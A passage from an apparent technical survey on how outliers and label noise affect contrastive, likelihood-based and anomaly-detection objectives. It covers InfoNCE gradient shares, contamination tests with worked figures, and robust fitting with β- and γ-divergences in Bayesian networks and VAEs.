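where E is the average over true pairs, Eₓ over ordinary x and Eᵤ over ordinary u. The first term comes from the bad pair itself. The last two come from shuffling, which pairs ū with ordinary frames and x̄ with ordinary sounds. Logistic regression has a similar formula with bounded factors in place of the exponentials. Neither objective is B-robust here either, and the γ-cross entropy, which multiplies g by a weight that vanishes for extreme scores, is their proposed remedy.

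These formulas average over infinitely many pairs. For an actual batch, the weight on each pair's g is more useful. The table gives these weights for a batch with T true and T shuffled pairs, omitting a common factor of 1/T.

| Objective | Weight of a true pair | Weight of a shuffled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 − σ(r), at most 1 | σ(r), at most 1 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Always 1 | T · eʳ / (sum of eʳ over the shuffled pairs), at most T |

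Suppose that one of 256 shuffled pairs has a score of 10 and the others have a score of 0. That pair receives 99% of the shuffled pairs' total weight under the Donsker–Varadhan objective, but only 0.8% under logistic regression. For true pairs, logistic regression is the more exposed objective. The Donsker–Varadhan weight of a true pair does not shrink as the fit improves, so if 5% of the pairs treated as true are false, they receive exactly 5% of the true-pair weight. Under logistic regression, well-fitted pairs lose weight, and badly fitted ones end up with most of it.

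### What unit-length features change

The proof that neither objective is B-robust assumes that scores and their gradients grow without limit as an input moves away from the data. Many current systems do not meet this assumption. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) describes normalised features as the setting used in modern contrastive learning. Normalising rescales the network's output vectors to length 1, and the score is their cosine similarity divided by a temperature τ. With τ = 0.1, the score lies between −10 and 10 for any input.

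*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that InfoNCE is Lipschitz continuous when feature lengths are bounded, as they are after rescaling. This means the loss changes at most in proportion to a change in the features. An outlier's influence also depends on how the features change with the network's weights, and rescaling helps here too. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 100 multiplies the output vector by 100 but leaves its direction unchanged. The unit-length feature and its gradient with respect to the weights therefore stay the same, so moving an outlier further out along a line from the origin does not increase its influence.

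The exception is an input with a very short output vector. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to the vector before rescaling has size

sin(angle between the two vectors) / (length of the vector).

At an angle of 90°, a vector of length 10 has a gradient of size 0.1, and a vector of length 0.5 has a gradient of size 2. In the same paper's experiments, unfamiliar inputs tended to have shorter vectors. After training on CIFAR-10 images, a network gave noticeably shorter vectors to images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. In a simulation with unequal class sizes, samples from rare classes also had shorter vectors. Unusual samples can therefore have larger gradients than ordinary ones at the same angle, whether they are outliers or rare valid examples.

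Capping the scores also limits the density ratios that a model can represent. The largest and smallest ratios can differ by a factor of at most e^(2/τ), which is about 485 million for τ = 0.1 but only 55 for τ = 0.5.

### Gradient share under InfoNCE

Bounded influence does not prevent a concentrated gradient. For a sample with one true partner and K random ones, called negatives, InfoNCE is

−log [ exp(c₊/τ) / (exp(c₊/τ) + Σ exp(cₖ/τ)) ],

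where c₊ is the cosine similarity with the true partner and cₖ is the similarity with negative k. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability P that the softmax assigns to the true partner. The gradient with respect to the true partner's score has size 1 − P. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, point out that the gradients of the negatives always add up to the same size.

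Let τ = 0.1, with 255 negatives at a cosine of 0, each of which contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum. A well-learned true pair at a cosine of 0.9 contributes e⁹ ≈ 8,103. P is then 8,103/8,358 ≈ 0.97, and the gradient is about 0.03. A false positive pair has a cosine near 0. P is then 1/256 and the gradient is about 0.996, or 33 times as large. If 5% of the pairs are false, their gradient share is

0.05 × 0.996 / (0.05 × 0.996 + 0.95 × 0.0305) ≈ 63%.

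With 1% false pairs the share is about 25%, and with 10% it is about 78%.

These figures are for gradients with respect to the scores. The sine factor from Draganov and colleagues increases the imbalance, because it is 1 for a pair at a cosine of 0 and 0.44 for a pair at 0.9. If all vectors have the same length and we count only the pull towards the partner, the share due to the 5% rises from 63% to about 80%.

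The result depends strongly on the temperature.

| Temperature τ | Gradient of a true pair at cosine 0.9 | Gradient share of 5% false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.0007 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 5% |

At a high temperature, even a well-aligned pair still has a large gradient, so false pairs do not stand out. Adding negatives has a similar effect. With 4,095 negatives at τ = 0.1, the false pairs' share falls to about 14%. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives the same joint dependence on temperature and number of negatives for a slightly different arrangement of similarities, and concludes that no single temperature suits every task. Working out how exposed a particular model is therefore requires putting its own temperature, batch size and typical cosines into the formula.

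A high temperature lowers the share but isn't necessarily the better choice. Wang and Liu found that the features performed clearly worse on later tasks in the limit of very high temperature, where all negatives receive equal weight.

Outliers can also enter as negatives. A negative's gradient is proportional to exp(cₖ/τ), so the most similar negatives dominate. If one of the 255 negatives has a cosine of 0.8 and the rest stay at 0, it receives 92% of the negatives' gradient. That negative also raises the gradient of a true pair at 0.9 from 0.03 to 0.29. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) lists this as a weakness of InfoNCE, because an outlier very similar to a sample can receive an exceptionally large weight. This can happen with a group of similar outliers, such as blank images, which have nearly the same features and so act as very hard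 negatives for one another.

A rare valid pair that the network has not learned yet, such as an object seen from two very different angles, may also have a cosine near 0 and a gradient of 0.996. If the network trains long enough to memorise a false pair, the pair's gradient falls, but the features then encode a connection that does not exist. *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (2022) shows that InfoNCE also fails a symmetry condition that protects some classification losses from wrong labels, and proposes RINCE as an alternative loss.

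### Recovery results that fail under small errors

In the theorem of Sasaki and colleagues, the error at any fixed source value shrinks to zero as ε does. Some other recovery results degrade less gradually.

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some recovery guarantees fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions. Several theorems guarantee recovery of the sources when the mixing function f belongs to a certain class, such as piecewise linear functions. But these can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, including functions that lead to entirely different sources. For example, if f is a piecewise linear approximation to the distance-dependent rotation of two normal sources, the sources are recoverable in theory, yet the data are almost the same as with no mixing.

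They tested this by starting a variational autoencoder at the correct solution and training it on such data. Training moved it from there to a simple rotation of the observed data. The data carried too little information about the true mixing to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

They also prove that if f nearly preserves local distances and the sources are independent and non-normal, the sources can still be recovered approximately. All these results concern errors in the assumed mixing function, not outliers. But the results do mean that a proof of recovery on clean, correctly specified data is weak evidence about recovery on data that are only nearly clean and correctly specified.

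A low training loss is also weak evidence. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes language models, ordinary classifiers and contrastive predictive coding, the method that introduced InfoNCE. It proves that two models in this family can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their predictions even though no linear transformation maps one model's features to the other's. The proof lets some output vectors grow arbitrarily long, so it does not directly cover unit-length features at a fixed temperature.

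They saw a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where some models performed about equally well but had quite different features. Contamination may therefore not be the cause of a difference between features learned from clean and from contaminated data. Training twice on the clean data, with different random starting weights, shows how large a difference to expect without outliers.

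## Measuring how much damage contamination does before changing the objective

Outliers may do little damage even when an objective is theoretically sensitive to them, because the gradients of bad samples partly cancel and a large dataset can outweigh them. Robust objectives lose some efficiency and can suppress rare valid examples, so it makes sense to measure the damage before switching to one. The usual way is to add known bad samples to clean data and see what changes.

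### A contamination test

The test starts from a dataset that is as clean as possible.

1. Set aside clean validation and test data, and never contaminate them.
2. Choose a contaminant that resembles the expected fault, such as wrong labels or records from a broken sensor.
3. Add it to the remaining data at several rates, keeping every clean sample. Save each contaminated dataset, so that a bad sample stays the same throughout training.
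4. Train models on the clean part alone and on each contaminated dataset, with at least three random seeds each, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
5. Score every model on the clean test data, both on its own task and with a linear classifier on frozen features.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps. They contaminated the training data of 11 detectors at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean data, used three seeds, and kept the validation and test sets clean.

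The contamination rates tested should bracket the real rate, which a trained classifier can help estimate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested such an estimate on CIFAR-10 images with human labelling errors. The true share of wrong labels was 39.4%, and one network's estimate was 38.8% after two epochs (passes over the data) but only 28.9% after 40. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, the same network's estimate was 9% after two epochs and 1% after 40. Early estimates can therefore be too high and late ones too low.

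Saving the contaminated data and reusing it in every epoch matters because a network can memorise fixed errors, while errors redrawn each epoch tend to average out. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) keeps the contamination fixed in self-supervised learning by assigning each image one corruption for all of training.

Models tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, which *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves for a two-layer convolutional network. A short trial run can therefore miss the damage, so the test models should train for as long as the real one will. The labels for the linear classifier in step 5 also need to be clean, because a linear classifier can overfit noisy labels even if the pretrained network never saw them. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies this problem.

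### Fixed clean data or fixed compute

Suppose we have 100,000 clean samples and add 25,000 outliers, so that ε is 20%. A model trained on only the clean samples processes 1 million samples in ten epochs. If we also train the contaminated model for ten epochs, it processes 1.25 million samples, of which 1 million are clean. If we instead stop it at 1 million samples, only 800,000 of them are clean.

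The first design fixes the amount of clean data and shows whether the outliers interfere with learning from the good samples. The second fixes the compute and shows the total damage from leaving the outliers in, including the training steps spent on them. A robust objective can reduce the interference but cannot recover those steps, while filtering the data can do both. The first design is therefore the better guide to choosing an objective. However, its contaminated model trains for longer than its clean one, so a second clean model trained for equally long would be a useful addition.

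### Half of the targets wrong

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared language models, image classifiers and image generators. They made bad data by replacing the target token in language modelling, and the class label in classification and image generation, with a random wrong one. In the main experiments they held the clean data fixed and added up to an equal amount of bad data, for an error rate of up to 50%. They also trained GPT-2 and the ImageNet-1000 classifier with fixed compute, but not the image generators. The image generators were diffusion models that take a class label as input. For these they measured label consistency, the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigns to the requested class.

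| Model and data | Score on clean data | No errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | Loss per token (nats) | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | Label consistency | 94.1% | 40.6% |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-100 | Label consistency | 65.2% | 17.0% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, ImageNet-10 | Accuracy | 62.3% | 50.8% |
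| Classifier, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Classifier, ImageNet-1000 | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Peng and Jin attribute the slight gain on ImageNet-1000 to the extra training. With compute fixed, accuracy fell to 71.1%, and the GPT-2 loss rose to 3.65 instead of 3.59. They explain the overall pattern by the total amount of correct data and by how much information the model's input carries about its target. A long text carries a lot of information about the next token, while a class label carries little about an image.

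At the standard batch size, GPT-2 failed to converge with error rates of 33% and 50%, so training used batches twice as large at 33% and twelve times as large at 50%. Larger batches help because the gradients of correct samples point in similar directions, while those of random errors do not. In an untrained GPT-2, the gradients of two correct samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0 for two corrupted samples. At 50% errors, doubling the batch from 4 to 8 samples raised the ratio of the summed correct gradient to the summed corrupted gradient from 3.0 to 3.8. This ratio is probably lower late in training, when the gradients of well-fitted samples have shrunk.

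The contamination in this design is milder than most real contamination for two reasons. Only the labels were corrupted, while the inputs stayed clean. The label errors were also redrawn in every epoch. Over the 600 epochs on ImageNet-1000, each image appeared with its correct label about 300 times and with any particular wrong label about 0.3 times, so the most frequent label of every image was still correct. In an archive with fixed wrong labels, a mislabeled image would have the same wrong label in every epoch.

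The ImageNet-100 runs also differ in how often the model saw each image with its correct label. The listed settings for the 50% run are a batch four times as large and 150 epochs instead of 300. Since an epoch covers the whole dataset whatever the batch size, the model apparently saw each image correctly labeled about 75 times, compared with 300 in the clean run. At error rates of 23% and 33%, the settings give about 150 correct viewings each, and the accuracies are almost the same, 57.6% and 57.2%. Having fewer correct viewings may therefore explain much of the drop in accuracy. ImageNet-10 is better evidence that label errors hurt accuracy on small datasets. With 33% errors, the model still saw each image correctly labeled 300 times, but accuracy fell from 62.3% to 54.6%.

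### Fitting the contaminated distribution or damaging the features

Clean test loss can rise because the features got worse or because the model has correctly learned the contaminated distribution. Peng and Jin do not separate these two causes, but a short calculation from their numbers does.

Let p(w) be the clean probability of the next token w, e the fraction of random targets and V the size of the vocabulary, which is 50,257 for GPT-2. The best possible fit to the contaminated data is

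(1 − e) · p(w) + e/V.

At e = 0.5 the second term is about 0.00001, which is negligible for most tokens in real text. The model therefore gives real tokens about half the probability it would without contamination, which raises its loss on clean text by about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The measured rise was 0.72 nats, so damage to the features accounts for at most about 0.03 nats.

The training loss also fits this account. A perfect fit would have a loss of about 3.56 nats on the correct half of the targets and 11.52 on the random half, for an average of 7.54. The measured loss was 7.58. The fixed-compute runs follow the same rule at every error rate.

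| Wrong tokens | Rise in clean loss from a perfect fit, −ln(1 − e) | Measured rise at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

When we know the contaminant, as we do in a test, we can remove this effect before scoring. Subtracting e/V from each predicted probability and dividing by 1 − e recovers the clean prediction. How much the loss still exceeds the clean model's is a better measure of damage.

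How much harm comes from fitting bad data correctly depends on how the model produces its output. A classifier outputs the most probable class, which is still the right one when half of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread over 999 classes. A sampler draws from the whole distribution, so it reproduces the errors. If half of the images labeled "cat" show something else, a diffusion model that has learned the data perfectly will draw something else half of the time when given that label. Similarly, about half of the tokens sampled from the contaminated GPT-2 would be random, although sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens would remove nearly all of the random ones.

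A diffusion model that fits the contaminated data perfectly should have a label consistency of about (1 − e) times the clean value, plus a small allowance for images that the classifier gets wrong.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-100, predicted | CIFAR-100, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 86% | 84% | 59% | 54% |
| 23% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 39% |
| 33% | 63% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
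| 50% | 47% | 41% | 33% | 17% |

This accounts for most of the fall on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, consistency at 50% label errors is only about half of the predicted value, so the model also learned the link between labels and images less well. This may be because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Image quality hardly changed on CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising because the mislabelled images were still real images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100.

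Peng and Jin also tried systematic errors, in which all the wrong labels for a class are the same other class. At an error rate of 33%, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% with random errors. At 50%, it fell to 40.7%. The right and wrong labels for each class are then equally common, so even a perfect fit could only pick between them at random and would score about 47%.

Fitting the mixture of clean and bad targets does not explain every result. With random errors on CIFAR-10, the correct class is still the most likely label, yet accuracy fell by ten points. In the translation and summarisation experiments, output from a barely trained model replaced half of the target texts, and the loss per token rose by 0.80 and 0.61 nats respectively. Because the bad targets are whole texts, fitting the mixture perfectly would raise the loss by at most 0.69 nats per text, which is very little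 per token. These runs had fixed compute and only half as many clean targets, so the rise may come from interference by the bad targets, from having less clean data, or from both. Training a model on the clean half alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### Studies that score the features

The loss calculation suggests that GPT-2's features were barely harmed, but only a test of the features can confirm it. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with a different contaminant in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They pre-trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText with passages of random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features on four text tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the model trained with 20% random text.

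The clean loss rose by only about 1%, or roughly 0.03 nats. If the same 20% of random tokens had been scattered through ordinary text as wrong targets, a model that fit the contaminated data perfectly would have had a clean loss 0.22 nats higher. Gibberish in separate passages raises the loss less because the model can use the context to predict whether the next token will be gibberish.

Ru and colleagues also found that a lower loss does not always mean better features. With 5% of tokens drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the clean loss was lower than with 5% uniform noise, but the linear classifiers' average accuracy fell to 69.8%. A small neural network using the same features scored 71.1%, as good as with the clean model's features. The information was apparently still there but harder to extract with a linear model.

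Fixed wrong labels do more harm. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images with one saved set of wrong labels per setting. As the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 80%, the accuracy of linear classifiers on the features, averaged over four depths, fell from 72.4% to 60.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100. The features also became less similar to those of a clean model, with linear CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical features, falling from 0.72 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10. The decline is more informative than the level, because two clean models with different seeds would not reach 1 either.

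The deepest layers changed most. When half of the labels were wrong, 29% of the mislabelled samples were closer to the centre of their recorded class than to the centre of their true class after the first block of layers, and 99.7% were after the last. But in MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the figure for the last block was only 21%. When later tasks will use the features, scoring several layers is worthwhile because an earlier layer may be less damaged than the last.

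Fan and Li also list an accuracy of 67.7% for ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 with 40% human labelling errors. That is far below the 85.4% that Peng and Jin measured with 50% random errors redrawn in every epoch. Human errors stay fixed across epochs, but this explains only part of the gap, because the training set-ups differ and people tend to confuse similar classes. Still, testing with redrawn random errors is likely to underestimate the damage from errors in a real archive.

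Testing features on data from a single source could hide the harm done by label noise. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), networks pre-trained with 5% wrong labels gave better linear classifiers on familiar kinds of data than networks pre-trained with clean labels. On unfamiliar kinds, according to Ru and colleagues, performance worsened as the noise increased.

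Some measures need no labels. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) computes the entropy of the normalised singular values of the feature matrix. The singular values show how much the features vary in each direction, so a higher entropy means that they vary in more directions. Entropy can rise because the network learned more useful distinctions or because it memorised noise, so the measure cannot replace testing the features on a task.

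### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors learn what normal data look like and flag whatever fits badly. Even a little contamination can make them much less reliable, because they depend on the low densities that outliers change most. Suppose a type of fault has a density of 10⁻⁶ under the target distribution and 0.1 among the outliers. With 1% contamination, its density rises to about 10⁻³ and its negative log-density falls from 13.8 to 6.9. A detector that flags values above 10 would then miss the fault. *IMPACT* (2026) describes this failure in time series, where models trained on contaminated data classify test anomalies as normal when they resemble the contaminants.

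*ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a contrastive objective. Its detector learns from computer logs by hiding a message, predicting that message's feature vector from the surrounding messages, and using InfoNCE to match the prediction to the right message. The test set came from a distributed file system's logs and had equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of anomalies found.

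| Contamination | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| 3% | 84.6% | 65.0% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 62.1% |

At 5% contamination, the trained detector had a lower F1 than the 66.7% that a detector flagging everything would get on this test set.

The real contamination rate was probably much lower than 5%. Dietz and colleagues describe the percentage as the share of abnormal sequences whose labels they flipped. Five per cent of the whole training set would be about 16,700 sequences, more than the 13,600 or so abnormal ones outside the test set. If they flipped 5% of those abnormal sequences, outliers made up about 0.2% of the training data.

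The precision and recall figures imply that the share of normal sequences flagged rose from about 5% to 33%. This is also odd, because a detector that had only learned to accept anomalies would have lower recall but no more false alarms. The alarm threshold may no longer have suited the new scores. A threshold-independent measure, such as the area under the ROC curve, would show whether the features themselves separate anomalies less well. The test also covers only one dataset.

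In the industrial study by Ozbek and colleagues, contamination hurt some methods far more than others. They added recorded attacks to normal training data from sensors in a water treatment testbed. At 1% contamination, the F1 of a recurrent autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simple linear method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even at 10%. Adding mild random noise to normal records instead of attacks hardly affected any detector. The autoencoder result may overstate the problem, because the added attack records could come from the same period as the test data. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), which covers 47 datasets, also reports that methods that do very well with clean training data often do much worse with contaminated data.

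### When to try a robust objective

The case for a robust objective is strongest in anomaly detection and other applications that rely on estimates of low densities, even when contamination is below 1%. A simpler model is worth testing alongside it, since PCA beat the contaminated autoencoder without any change of objective.

When a model generates samples from a learned distribution, fitting contaminated data more closely does not help, and neither does adding data with the same share of errors. For class-conditional diffusion models, the options are to correct the labels or to use a robust loss designed for these models.

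For classifiers and features, the damage depends mostly on the size of the dataset and the kind of error. With tens of thousands of images and fixed wrong labels, as in the CIFAR experiments, it is large enough to justify trying a robust loss. The standard objective is a reasonable default for a million images or billions of tokens with scattered random errors, and InfoNCE has also lost little performance on some contaminated image benchmarks. Systematic errors are harder to handle at any scale. Once a wrong label is as common as the right one, a robust loss cannot separate the two without some clean labels.

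## Replacing the likelihood with a β- or γ-divergence

A heavy-tailed density such as the Student-t protects against outliers by changing the model. An alternative is to keep the model and fit it with a β- or γ-divergence instead of the KL divergence. These divergences weight each sample by a power of its density under the model, so samples that the model fits badly have little influence on the fit.

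### Definitions and objectives

Let g be the density of the data and p(x; θ) the model. Basu and colleagues introduced the β-divergence in 1998 under the name density power divergence:

D_β(g ‖ p) = (1/β) ∫ g^(1+β) dx − ((1+β)/β) ∫ g·p^β dx + ∫ p^(1+β) dx.

The γ-divergence, which Futami and colleagues take from a 2008 paper by Fujisawa and Eguchi, has the same three integrals inside logarithms:

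D_γ(g ‖ p) = (1/(γ(1+γ))) log ∫ g^(1+γ) dx − (1/γ) log ∫ g·p^γ dx + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ p^(1+γ) dx.

Both become the KL divergence as β or γ goes to 0. (This β is unrelated to the β-VAE, where β multiplies a penalty on the code.)

The integral of g^(1+β) does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. The integral of g·p^β is the average of p^β over the data, which we can replace with an average over the N samples. This leaves two objectives to minimise:

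- β: −((1+β)/β) · (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ; θ)^β + ∫ p^(1+β) dx
- γ: −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σ p(xᵢ; θ)^γ] + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ p^(1+γ) dx

Under maximum likelihood, the loss on a sample goes to infinity as the model's density at that sample goes to zero, whereas under a β- or γ-divergence a sample with zero density adds nothing to the sum over samples.

### How the weights arise

The derivative of p^β with respect to θ is β·p^β·s, where s is the score, the derivative of log p. Setting the derivative of each objective to zero gives

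- β: (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)^β s(xᵢ) = ∫ p^(1+β) s dx
- γ: Σ p(xᵢ)^γ s(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)^γ = ∫ p^(1+γ) s dx / ∫ p^(1+γ) dx

With β = 0, every weight is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the equation reduces to maximum likelihood. For larger β, the right-hand side is a correction term equal to the expected value of the left-hand side when the data come from the model, which keeps the estimator unbiased on clean data.

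The correction matters most when estimating a variance, because weights that favour samples near the centre make clean normal data look too narrow. At β = 0.5, the weighted variance is two thirds of the true variance. Repeatedly refitting the variance without the correction, using each estimate to set the next weights, would converge to half the true variance.

### Refitting the Gaussian example

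Take again the 95 ordinary samples around 0 and the five outliers at 20, with the variance fixed at 1. The correction for the mean is zero by symmetry, so both divergences lead to the same equation:

Σ exp(−β(xᵢ − μ)²/2) · (xᵢ − μ) = 0.

At β = 0.5 and μ = 0, a sample at distance 1 has 78% of the weight of a sample at the centre, and one at distance 2 has 37%. An outlier at 20 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the fitted mean is practically 0. It is 1 under maximum likelihood and 0.09 with clipped gradients.

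A valid sample at distance 3 also keeps only 11% of its weight, which makes the estimate less efficient. On clean normal data, the variance of the estimated mean rises by a factor of ((1+β)/√(1+2β))³. *Robust estimation via γ-divergence for diffusion processes* (Nakagawa and Shimizu, 2026) obtains the same formula for the drift of a randomly moving quantity.

| β or γ | Efficiency for the mean |
|---|---|
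| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 65% |

At γ = 0.5, the estimator needs about 119 clean samples to match the precision of the ordinary mean with 100. The standard deviation is harder to estimate, and the formula for the γ-divergence gives an efficiency of 71%.

The equation also has a solution near μ = 20, where the five outliers have full weight and the 95 ordinary samples have almost none. The objective is much lower at the solution near 0, because the average weight is 0.78 there and only 0.05 at the one near 20. But an optimiser that starts above about 11 will move towards 20, and one that starts at 10 will barely move because the gradient there is less than a millionth.

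When the outliers are at 20, the maximum likelihood fit is at 1, which is a good starting point. When they are at 200, the fit is at 10, and training from there stalls. The median is a safer starting point because it is about 0.07 in both cases. Networks have no starting point this simple, but we can train from several and keep the fit with the lowest robust loss.

### When contamination is heavy

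The β- and γ-divergences behave differently when a model has to fit more than a centre. Suppose a fraction ε of the data lies so far out that p^β is practically zero there. The average of p^β over all the data is then (1 − ε) times its average over the clean data.

In the γ objective, the logarithm turns the factor 1 − ε into an additive constant, −(1/γ) log(1 − ε), which does not depend on θ, so the clean solution remains a solution for any ε. In the β objective, the factor shrinks the data term but leaves ∫ p^(1+β) dx unchanged, so the solution changes.

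For a standard normal target and β = 0.5, the fitted standard deviation is 1.02 with 5% distant outliers, 1.16 with 30% and 1.26 with 40%. With γ = 0.5, it stays at 1.00. Nakagawa and Shimizu's formulas show the same contrast for small contamination. Both estimators are redescending for the location, but only the γ version is redescending for the scale. Under the β-divergence, a very distant outlier still has a small, constant influence on the scale.

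This advantage depends on the outliers having almost no density under the model. When the variance is estimated rather than fixed, the γ objective can also fall to minus infinity if the model shrinks onto a single sample. At β = 0.5, the β objective falls to minus infinity only if more than 27% of the samples have exactly the same value. Ghosh and Jana keep the standard deviation above a fixed limit, which is 0.001 in their experiments with the β-divergence.

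### The correction integral in deep models

Both objectives contain an integral of p^(1+β) over every possible input, which is intractable for most deep density models. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, it is a sum of 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) terms. In a variational autoencoder, even the density p(x) of a single image is an intractable integral over the code z.

The deep methods avoid this problem by applying the divergence to a simpler, conditional density.

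| Method | Density that sets the weights | Correction term |
|---|---|---|
| Regression network | Target given input | Integral over one number, known in closed form for common error densities |
| Classifier | Label given input | Sum over the classes |
| VAE for images | Image given code | Constant for a Gaussian with fixed variance; product over pixels for black-and-white images |
| VAE for tables | Each column given code | Constant for numbers; sum over categories otherwise |

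The weights then measure how well the network predicts a sample, not how unusual the sample is. An unusual input whose target the network predicts well keeps its full weight, as does an outlier that a VAE reconstructs accurately. These methods therefore stop protecting a network once it has memorised the outliers.

### Robust variational inference

Futami and colleagues applied this idea to networks with a distribution q over the weights. They choose q to minimize the β- or γ-divergence from data to model, averaged over q, plus 1/N times the KL divergence from q to the prior. If q is unrestricted, the optimal q is proportional to the prior times exp(−N · robust cross-entropy). This replaces the usual Bayesian posterior, which has the likelihood in place of the exponential.

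They prove that both divergences bound the influence of outlying inputs and targets, even in ReLU networks. In the earlier network with one active ReLU unit, weights of 1 and a target of 0, an input of 20 produced a gradient of 400 under the Gaussian likelihood. At β = 0.1, the β-divergence multiplies that gradient by e⁻²⁰, which reduces it to below 10⁻⁶, while an input of 2 keeps 82% of its gradient.

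With tanh units, the influence of an extreme input stays bounded but does not fall to zero. Futami and colleagues suggest that saturated units pass ordinary-looking values to the next layer, so the sample's weight hardly falls. Label errors are also reduced less with tanh than with ReLU in their effect on the model. Compared with ordinary inference, using β = 0.1 reduced the average effect of flipping one training label by a factor of about 7 with tanh and 50 with ReLU.

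The next table gives some of their results on real datasets, with outliers in both inputs and targets. They chose β and γ by cross-validation.

| Dataset and measure | Outliers | Ordinary inference | β-divergence | γ-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, error | 0% | 8.87 | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Concrete, error | 20% | 16.8 | 8.15 | 9.25 |
| Spam, accuracy | 0% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Spam, accuracy | 20% | 60.6% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
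| EEG, accuracy | 0% | 72.8% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| EEG, accuracy | 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 72.2% |

On the concrete data, both divergences also did better than the Student-t likelihood, whose error was 11.1 with 20% outliers. On the EEG data with 20% outliers, the β-divergence gave no protection and the γ-divergence gave a lot, which fits the theory about heavy contamination. But the β-divergence did better on the concrete data, so neither is always better. Results also varied widely between runs. Ordinary inference on the spam data had a standard deviation of 48 points with 20% outliers, so its average mixes good runs with complete failures.

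### Robust variational autoencoders

A standard VAE maximises the log-density of the input given its code, minus the KL divergence from the code's distribution q(z|x) to a standard normal prior p(z). Akrami and colleagues replaced the log-density and maximised, on average over codes drawn from q,

((1+β)/β) · (p(x|z)^β − 1) − ∫ p(x|z)^(1+β) dx − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

When an image has almost no weight, only the KL term still affects its code, pulling it towards the prior. The decoder then turns the code into something that resembles ordinary data. This matches the results on handwritten digits with 10% noise images. At β = 0.005, the robust VAE reconstructed noise as digits, and the arrangement of the digits in the code space hardly changed.

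The β-divergence bounds an outlier's influence only through the reconstruction term. The KL term does not downweight outliers, and in a ReLU encoder its gradient can grow without limit as an input moves away from the rest of the data. This is less of a problem for images, because pixel values have a limited range.

Useful values of β are far smaller for images than in one dimension, because the density of an image is a product of hundreds of pixel probabilities. Suppose a digit has a negative log-likelihood of 150 nats. Its weight is e^(−0.75), or 0.47, at β = 0.005, but would be e^(−75) at β = 0.5. A noise image whose 784 pixels are coin flips has a negative log-likelihood of about 543 nats if the decoder assigns each pixel value probability ½, so its weight at β = 0.005 is 0.07.

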